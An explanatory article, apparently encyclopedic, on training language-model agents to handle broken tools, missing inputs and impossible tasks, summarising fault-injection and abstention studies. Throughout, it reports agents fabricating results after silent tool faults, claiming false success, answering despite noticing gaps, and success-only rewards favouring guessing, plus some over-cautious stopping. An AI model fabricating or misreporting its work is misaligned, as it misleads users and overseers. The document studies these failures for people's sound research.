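# Graceful degradation training for language models: teaching models to handle failure, and how far the lesson carries

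## What is graceful degradation in a language model, and why does ordinary training work against it?

Graceful degradation training is further training that exposes a language model to broken tools, missing inputs and tasks it cannot complete, so that it recovers where it can and otherwise stops safely and reports the failure. Most of the direct work on it dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of that work concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as opening files, querying databases and running code.

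Suppose a user asks such an agent for a company's total revenue last year. The agent opens a sales file that should cover twelve months, but the file breaks off in June, with no error message. The agent can read the file again, in case the first read ended early, or look for the missing figures elsewhere, perhaps in the accounting database. It can give the total for January to June and say that the rest is missing. Or it can add up the rows it has and present the sum as the year's revenue.

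Reading again and turning to the database are attempts at recovery, which means completing the task correctly despite the fault. Reporting the gap is a fallback, a safe outcome that is not success. Other fallbacks are abstention (declining to give an answer), undoing changes and handing the task over. The wrong total is a fabrication, because the agent asserts a result that its evidence does not support. It also looks the most like a finished job, because the user sees the kind of number they wanted and has no reason to open the file.

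### The engineering background

Engineers used the term "graceful degradation" before language models existed. They call a system fault-tolerant if it keeps full performance when a part fails, as a building does when its backup generator replaces all the power lost in an outage. A system that degrades gracefully loses some performance and keeps the rest. For example, a building with too little backup power might dim its lights and slow its lifts. A brittle system works acceptably up to some limit and then fails completely.

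A language model degrades gracefully if, when something goes wrong, its performance declines gradually and it doesn't hide the failure. Openness matters more here than in most engineering because a language model's failures can be harder to notice than a server outage. For example, a model can write a fluent summary of a file it never managed to open, with no outward sign that anything failed.

Software engineers usually build graceful degradation into the code around a component. Google Cloud's guide *Design for graceful degradation* recommends limiting the rate of requests under heavy load, dropping the excess early and handling partial errors and retries. Its example is Google Search, which under high load prioritises results from higher-ranked pages, which may make the results less accurate, and recomputes them when the load falls. Developers of AI products write similar rules into the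 program that calls a model, such as repeating a failed request or switching to a backup model when the main one is down.

Such rules are outside the subject here, which is how the model itself has learned to behave when it receives a bad result. Surrounding code can easily catch a timeout, because a timeout produces an error code. It is much less likely to catch the fault in the sales file, which opens normally and contains valid numbers. Finding that fault requires comparing the file's contents with the request, and in most agents the model has to do this. One engineering practice does apply directly to models. Google Cloud advises teams to simulate overload regularly, and developers can similarly use fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults while training or testing a model.

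### Five kinds of failure

Different failures call for different responses, and a training method that suits one may do nothing for another.

| Kind of failure | Example | What training aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit tool fault | A database query times out and returns an error message | Retry or take another route; if neither works, report that the data could not be obtained |
| Silent tool fault | The sales file stops in June without warning | Detect the mismatch, check it, then recover or report the gap |
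| Missing input | A user asks about an attached photo, but the message contains no photo | Point out that the photo is missing and ask for it, without describing one |
| Impossible task | A user wants code that passes two tests which contradict each other | Establish that no solution exists and explain why |
| Task beyond the model's ability | A proof exists, but the model cannot find it | Attempt the task when success is likely; otherwise stop, undo any changes and hand it over |

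When a tool fails, a correct answer is often still within reach, so the agent should try to recover before resorting to a fallback. Silent faults add a step because they produce no error message. The agent has to notice the problem itself, for example that a file meant to cover a year contains only six months. When an input is missing, retrying doesn't help because only the user can supply it.

A model may be unable to tell whether a task is impossible or just too hard for it, since both produce one failed try after another. The two cases call for different reports, because an impossible task requires the user to change the request, while another model or a person might still complete a task that is only too hard for this model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks that are too hard for the model. It aims for a model that solves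 the tasks it can solve reliably and, for the rest, reverts its changes, tells the user it is stuck or passes the task to a different model. No error message shows that a task is beyond a model's ability, so the model has to decide when to stop based on its own estimate of its chances.

Every row of the table also carries the opposite risk, that the model stops when it could have succeeded. A model that always stops makes no errors but is useless, so researchers have to measure how much successful work a model loses by being cautious.

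Developers have begun to write this kind of behaviour into their rules. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). However, the company was still consulting on the draft and had not yet trained models on it, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

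### How models ordinarily learn

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, which mainly uses two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples. A developer might collect transcripts in which an agent calls the right tools and returns the right answer, and training then raises the probability of the words in those transcripts. The method uses no reward and counts every example equally, so what the model learns about failure depends on what the examples contain. If the tools work in every transcript, no transcript shows what to do after a timeout.

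In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, from the request through all the tool calls to the final answer, is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. Where a program can check the answer, the reward is often simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a binary reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a wrong number, an empty reply and an accurate statement that half the data are missing all score 0.

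*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used RL algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task (64 per question in DeepSeek's own run), and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

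Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Some earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage therefore measures an attempt only against the other attempts on the same prompt.

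### Why success-only reward pays for guessing

If the accounting database is down too, the agent in the sales file example has no sound way to find the true total. It could still extrapolate from the first half of the year. If that guess passes the checker 5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, its expected reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. Reporting the gap always earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of passing. Arora and colleagues also start from the point that a safe fallback always has a lower expected reward than a long shot when only success is rewarded.

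GRPO uses this difference to update the model. Suppose that one of twenty attempts at the revenue task is a lucky guess, fifteen are wrong guesses and four are honest reports of the gap. The mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +4.4, while the wrong guesses and honest reports all get about −0.23. In general, if a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A lucky guess therefore gets a larger advantage when success is rarer, and the update pushes the model more strongly towards whatever produced it.

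If all twenty attempts fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so the task gives the update no direction. This happens when a task is strictly impossible and the checker is reliable, and training then neither penalizes the model for inventing a result nor rewards it for reporting the problem. An unreliable checker is worse, because the only attempts rewarded are the ones it wrongly accepts.

*DeepSeekMath* also reports a result that suggests why an unrewarded habit might fade. RL made the model's majority answer over several tries more accurate, but it did not increase the share of problems that the model solved at least once in those tries. DeepSeek's researchers inferred that RL had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding much basic ability. If RL on agents similarly selects among behaviours that a model already shows, a model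 that sometimes reports a gap may do so less often simply because reporting is never rewarded. This is an extrapolation from one small model and two sets of mathematics problems.

Success-only reward supports recovery, one part of graceful degradation, provided that tools sometimes break during training so the model can practice. When a second read would return the whole file, retrying leads to the true total and earns 1. But success-only reward works against fallback, because a binary reward scores fallback the same as fabrication.

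### The same incentive in benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the argument more general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They trace hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, through both stages of training. The errors first arise in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen such a fact only once has little to distinguish it from a made-up one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining.

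Post-training ought to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues think many survive because of how the field grades models. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should always guess. They prove that if a grader awards only 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the result matters because many tests are graded this way.

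"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an abstention may still score below an answer that contains hallucinations. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software repairs pass a set of automatic checks, so the problem extends to the kind of work agents do. Four of the ten also use language models as graders, which occasionally mark confident wrong answers as correct.

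OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because accuracy leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that post-training destroys a model's calibration by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before RL and worse calibration after it. This loss is a serious problem for graceful degradation, because a model needs a usable estimate of its chances of success to decide when to stop.

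OpenAI also compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. O4-mini would rank first on accuracy, but the newer model was right about 46% of the time when it answered, compared with about 24% for o4-mini. The models differ in much besides their readiness to abstain, so the comparison cannot establish that scoring caused the difference. It does show that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

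As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence target, $t$, in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the 5% guess at the year's revenue is worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. Reporting the gap, at 0, is now the better choice. On the SimpleQA figures, the same rule would give o4-mini −51 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, which reverses their order. Training rewards that rank a fallback above an error apply similar reasoning inside RL.

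An exam question is a simplified model of an agent's task, however, because a wrong answer only loses marks. Arora and colleagues note that an agent's wrong action can corrupt a database or ship broken code, and that the user has to check the work. The right threshold for stopping therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

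## What do models do when a tool fails or returns bad data?

Rewarding models only for success favours guessing over reporting a failure. To test whether trained models behave this way, researchers inject faults into the models' tools. In these tests, models usually respond when a tool returns an error message, but they often miss bad data that comes without one.

### How a fault-injection test works

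A tester gives an agent an ordinary task, such as adding up the revenue in a sales file, and places a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through unchanged but returns an error message or altered data for one particular call. The tester built the files, so they know the right total and can compare the agent's final answer with it.

Choosing where to inject a fault is difficult because models take different routes through a task, and a fault in a tool that the model never calls tests nothing. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) disables whichever useful function the agent tries first. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attaches the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that it affects whichever one the agent picks. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) removed a tool that the reference solution uses,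 but in 29% of those trials the agent never called it.

The tester also decides whether the fault persists when the agent retries. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a timeout has a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, but a denied file permission persists through every retry. An agent should retry after the timeout and look elsewhere after the denial.

Researchers separately choose whether a fault is explicit or silent. An explicit fault returns an error message, while a silent fault returns data in the expected format but with incorrect content. Silent faults can still be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues have a language model write theirs and instruct it to make the corruption obvious to any reader, for example by breaking a law of physics or contradicting another field in the same result.

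Finally, the tester controls whether another route to the answer exists. An agent that gives up when one exists has stopped too early, but when none exists, an honest report of the failure is the best possible outcome. Wang and colleagues guarantee a second route. Zhu and colleagues list every valid route in advance, which lets them count wasted calls. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, close off every route, so the agent can only report the failure or give an answer its evidence doesn't support.

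### Finding another route

Wang and colleagues tested recovery in an early study, using a benchmark of 830 database questions and 4,450 functions. The functions have meaningless names, so the agent has to search for them by description. Each question has two separate sets of functions that can answer it. When the agent calls its first useful function, it receives a message that the function is unavailable and it should try another.

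All five models tested did much worse under this fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% correct to 41.1%, and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Larger models scored higher overall but were no more resilient. Much of the difficulty was in the search, since the right function never appeared in the agent's search results in 53% to 66% of the failed runs. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 just three functions, the fault lowered its score only slightly.

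Zhu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tasks. Silent faults were much harder to recover from than explicit ones, even with a prompt warning that tools might fail. On average, the models recovered from 81% of temporary explicit faults but only about 28% of temporary silent ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and about 18%.

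With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed between 25% and 28% of tasks under silent faults, up from about 6% without it. It completed 77% when the tools worked. Model size helped less. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery.

Both benchmarks record a failure whether an agent honestly gives up too early or invents an answer, and a binary training reward treats the two the same way.

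### RetryRealistic

Kaynar and colleagues built a test called RetryRealistic that does separate them. Its agents use eight tools to work with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has a known answer and a designed alternative route. The researchers ran each of four agents three times on every compatible pairing of a task with one of nine fault types, which gave 2,100 faulted runs. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then compared each final answer with the known one.

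| Agent | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |
| All four | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly at similar rates, but when they didn't, Haiku fabricated an answer about half the time and DeepSeek about a sixth of the time. In one fabricated answer, an agent that had received only half the rows reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000. The true total was $48,750.

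The last column covers more than its name suggests, including runs that ended with no answer and runs in which the agent said only that it had written its results to a file. Some of the weaker models' failures may have been unrelated to the fault.

The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | On retry | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Still partial | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
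| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | Clears half the time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Clears half the time | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Script exits with an error | Always fails | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | Always fails | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
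| Database locked | Clears half the time | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Every agent fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data, including DeepSeek-V4, which did so in 27.2% of those runs. The pooled rate of 38.3% probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the result had only one row.

Agents denied permission to a file produced the most honest failures and almost never recovered. This is partly because the rules stopped them from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7% correct to 81.9% on this fault, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. Outside a test, somebody may have locked the file deliberately, so an agent that stops and reports the lock may be doing the right thing.

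Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. Their analysis supports only a weak version of this claim, because fault type accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for about 4%. Most of the variation came from other sources, such as differences between tasks and between runs.

### Why agents build on bad data

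Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. This differs from fabrication under pressure, which would follow a string of failed retries.

Their retry figures fit this account. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs. Agents that retried it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, and 82.2% of their runs ended in honest failure.

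However, the comparison is weaker than it looks because partial data never produces a visible failure. Nearly all of the 324 partial-data runs therefore fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate, which would be roughly 15% without them. When an agent was denied permission or asked to log in, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often it retried. Fabrication didn't rise with retries, which counts against the pressure explanation, but the figures don't show that retrying makes an agent more honest.

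When the fault was partial or malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues also counted how many times the agent repeated the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. But an agent can notice bad data and turn to another source without repeating the call, so a low count doesn't prove that the agent missed the problem.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that used the same 27 tasks, with the fault at the same point, and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, about 20% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The message also raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, presumably because agents that knew the data was missing looked for it elsewhere. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs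 with partial data and in none with the message, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate barely changed (37% and 33%).

Written reasoning seems to help an agent catch the problem. When the researchers removed the reasoning agents wrote before each action, correct answers stayed at 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. On partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%.

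Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value helped mainly when the fault was explicit. It cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6% but left it at 40% on partial data, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Combining supervision by a stronger model with a code check of final answers against tool outputs cut fabrication to 13.4% overall. It didn't reduce fabrication on partial data, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

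Sethi and colleagues found an even larger difference between explicit and silent faults. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable tool results and counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or invented a reason for refusing, such as a policy. No response was dishonest when the tool's status field read "error", but when it read "ok", 3.5% to 45.3% were, depending on what was wrong with the data.

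Among the silent faults, truncated results had the lowest fabrication rate. The apparent conflict with RetryRealistic arises because the two tests truncate data differently. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, the result breaks off before the requested value, so the agent has nothing to pass on. In RetryRealistic, the agent can still compute a total from half a sales file. The highest rate in Sethi and colleagues' test came from results with a redaction mark in place of the value. Their test counts a response that simply repeats the mark as a fabrication, although a user would spot it more easily than a plausible wrong total.

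Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding a prompt instruction that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. They think this worked because the instruction made failure an allowed outcome. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. But every tool result in their test was unusable, so they could not measure how often this requirement leads a model to reject good data.

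### Noticing, replanning and recovering

An agent that misses a fault needs a different remedy from one that notices the fault but can't work around it. Kraishan scored noticing and working around faults separately, using 24 multi-step tasks, six models and 1,920 trials. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally unless they were to a tool that had been removed.

An agent counted as noticing a problem if a language model, given the tool call, its result and the agent's next words, judged that the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told whether the trial contained a fault. An agent counted as replanning if its next action used a different tool or different arguments, and as recovering if the files, bookings or other records ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

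Fault-free trials supplied a baseline for both noticing and recovery:

| Condition | Treated the result as a problem (%) | Same end state as a fault-free run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

Agents noticed the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall, although each fault requires a different response. They noticed the wrong value in only 58.8% of trials. Some of those detections may reflect general wariness, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

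The baseline for recovery is 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task reached the same end state. A recovery rate near 60% is therefore within ordinary variation, and only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. A wrong value can still do harm that this measure misses, because the end state includes what the agent changed but not what it told the user. For example, an agent can give the user a corrupted account balance without changing any records.

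Noticing a fault was only loosely connected to recovering from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered modestly more often, but this difference became statistically uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which are trained to deliberate before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. This seems to conflict with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that removing written reasoning increases fabrication, but they changed one feature of the same agents, while Kraishan compared models with different training. Kraishan's measure also relies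 on what an agent writes, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, so it is only a reason not to assume that reasoning models are safer under faults.

### How the delivery of an error changes the response

An agent's reaction also depends on how the error reaches it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the error text the same and varying its place in the conversation. Its first study used three types of error: temporary errors, where the model should repeat the call; fixable errors, where it should correct an argument; and permanent errors, where it should stop and tell the user.

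Agents normally see an error inside the tool's result. When errors appeared there, Qwen3-8B never repeated the call after a temporary error and always stopped after a permanent one. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call after 98% of temporary errors and stopped after only 2% of permanent ones. Neither model adjusted much to the kind of error, so a test with only one kind would have made one of them look excellent.

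Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's request. Qwen3-8B now repeated the call after every temporary error, but it stopped after only 60% of permanent ones. When they added a sentence explaining the type of error, the model again stopped after every permanent one.

The same note did not help Llama-3.1-8B stop. Even when explicitly told not to call any tool again, it stopped in 0 of 60 cases. When the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. A model that handles errors badly in one test may therefore do well when the same error is presented differently. This complicates comparisons before and after training, because part of a gain could come from learning how one system presents its errors.

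A smaller experiment with a coding agent shows that explicit faults can also end in fabrication. The agent had to fetch data, write a result file and pass a set of tests, but the data service refused access and returned a message that a token was required. With only that message, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. Without the data, the contents had to be made up. When the researchers added a note with guidance in a new user message, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Six tasks are too few for precise rates.

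### Scoring the outcomes

Telling a fabrication from an honest failure means reading thousands of final answers, and researchers mostly use language models as judges. They often measure a judge's reliability with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

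Kaynar and colleagues asked two judges to sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The judges agreed on 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). When they instead compared each final answer with the known right answer and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of the same runs (kappa 0.91). A run can contain both a retry loop and a fabrication, but its final answer fits one outcome much more clearly. Kraishan also found higher agreement on a simpler question when checking a model judge against a human. Kappa was 0.47 for sorting reactions to a fault into three kinds and 0.69 for deciding whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

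Both judges in the RetryRealistic comparison were Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared mistakes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows that judges who lack the right answer can agree and still be wrong. Its benchmark stored descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" in place of correct values. Three human annotators working from these descriptions agreed closely (kappa 0.88). Gurram then wrote a program that recomputed what the tools should have returned and checked the agents' calls and answers against it. The program and the human majority disagreed on 18 runs. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of them and the humans in none, with two unclear.

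The choice of scorer can hide most of a fault's effect. Gurram compared runs of the same task with and without one wrong argument inserted into the first tool call. The wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points when a program scored the runs, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three model judges scored them from descriptions.

Gurram also found that agents reported tool results without running any tool, in up to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. Much of this happened because the surrounding code let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run before the tool could execute.

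## What do models do when the request itself cannot be met?

Retrying a call or switching tools can get around a broken tool, but neither helps when the problem lies in the request. A user might leave out a fact that the answer depends on, forget to attach a file, or ask for code that satisfies two contradictory tests. In evaluations, models often fill in the missing information or work around the contradiction instead of pointing out the problem, sometimes after their reasoning has identified it. How often they do this depends heavily on how the user or developer words the request.

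### Questions with no definite answer

Suppose a dog owner tells a model that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example to explain why a model needs to know when not to answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sort the unanswerable questions into six overlapping kinds:

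| Kind of question | Why no definite answer is possible | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | How many inhabited planets are there? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who leads the league this week? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | Which city is the nicest to live in? |
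| Underspecified context | The accompanying material lacks a necessary fact | A maths problem without its figures |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | How tall is the tower? |

Some of the maths and science questions come from ordinary benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues copied each problem and deleted everything before its final question, so a request such as "How many apples are left?" appears without the information needed to answer it.

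Abstention here includes any response that avoids a direct answer, for example by admitting ignorance, adding caveats, pointing out what is unanswerable or answering only part of the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and response and judges whether the response abstains. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, reports 82.3% accuracy for the same judge. At either rate, small differences between models could easily come from the judge's errors.

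### Precision, recall and F1

Three measures summarise how well a model chooses when to abstain. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted, recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, and F1 combines the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{abstentions on unanswerable questions}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{abstentions on unanswerable questions}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

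$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take a test of 100 questions, 40 of them unanswerable, and compare a selective model with one that always abstains:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 of 40 | 5 of 60 | 80% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Always abstains | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |

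The model that always abstains has perfect recall, and its F1 is only slightly lower than the selective model's, even though the selective model attempts 55 of the 60 answerable questions and it attempts none. The gap can disappear when a test contains more unanswerable questions. Arora and colleagues used a version of AbstentionBench with 8,220 prompts, of which 3,678 are unanswerable. A model that always abstained would have an F1 of about 0.62 pooled across all prompts, so a score near 0.6 on that set is not evidence of good judgement.

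Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without cause. That suits ordinary models but would be a poor way to assess a model trained to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of Arctic science questions, uses a version of recall that also penalises wrong answers to answerable questions, so its figures aren't comparable with AbstentionBench's.

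### Why better reasoning didn't bring better abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average in two models, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. The drop appeared even in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. Giving one of the two, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

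The Tülu 3 family of models helps locate the cause, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training and Kirichenko and colleagues could measure abstention in each copy. For most kinds of question, abstention recall rose during supervised fine-tuning and a later stage of training on preferred responses. It then fell after RL that rewarded verifiably correct results, as one would expect if rewarding only success favours guessing. For questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples contained few such questions.

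The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used a language model to check whether each model recognised in its reasoning that information was missing, and separately whether it abstained in its final answer. The models they tested solved most well-specified problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones, with the lowest figure coming from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model. After RL on questions with missing premises, another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, recognised the gap in 77.8%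 of cases and abstained in 63.6%. So on at least 14% of the questions, it recognised that information was missing and answered anyway.

Anthropic's tests of more recent models also show that accuracy and abstention can change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Yet it was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Opus 5 made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall. The factual questions in these tests have answers that the model may not know, so the results are little help in predicting how it handles questions that nobody could answer.

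### Missing attachments and pressure from the user

Even when an agent has clearly detected that it can't open an attachment, the user may still insist on a summary. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests only what a model tells the user in this situation. Each of its 100 tasks gives the model a request and the record of a failed tool call. The model can't retry or choose another tool, so it can only write a reply to the user.

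The tasks cover five families of failure, with 20 tasks each: unavailable retrieval, missing attachments, failed execution, denied permission and stale data. In each family, four tasks are worded neutrally, and the other 16 are split evenly among four kinds of pressure. The user may expect a particular answer, say the matter is urgent, force a choice or ask the model to conceal the failure.

Human annotators looked for two violations. False success is an unsupported claim that the action or task succeeded, such as "the tests pass" after the test program crashed. Fabricated detail is specific content that the model had no evidence for, such as a figure from a file it never opened. The annotators also recorded whether the reply was useful, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

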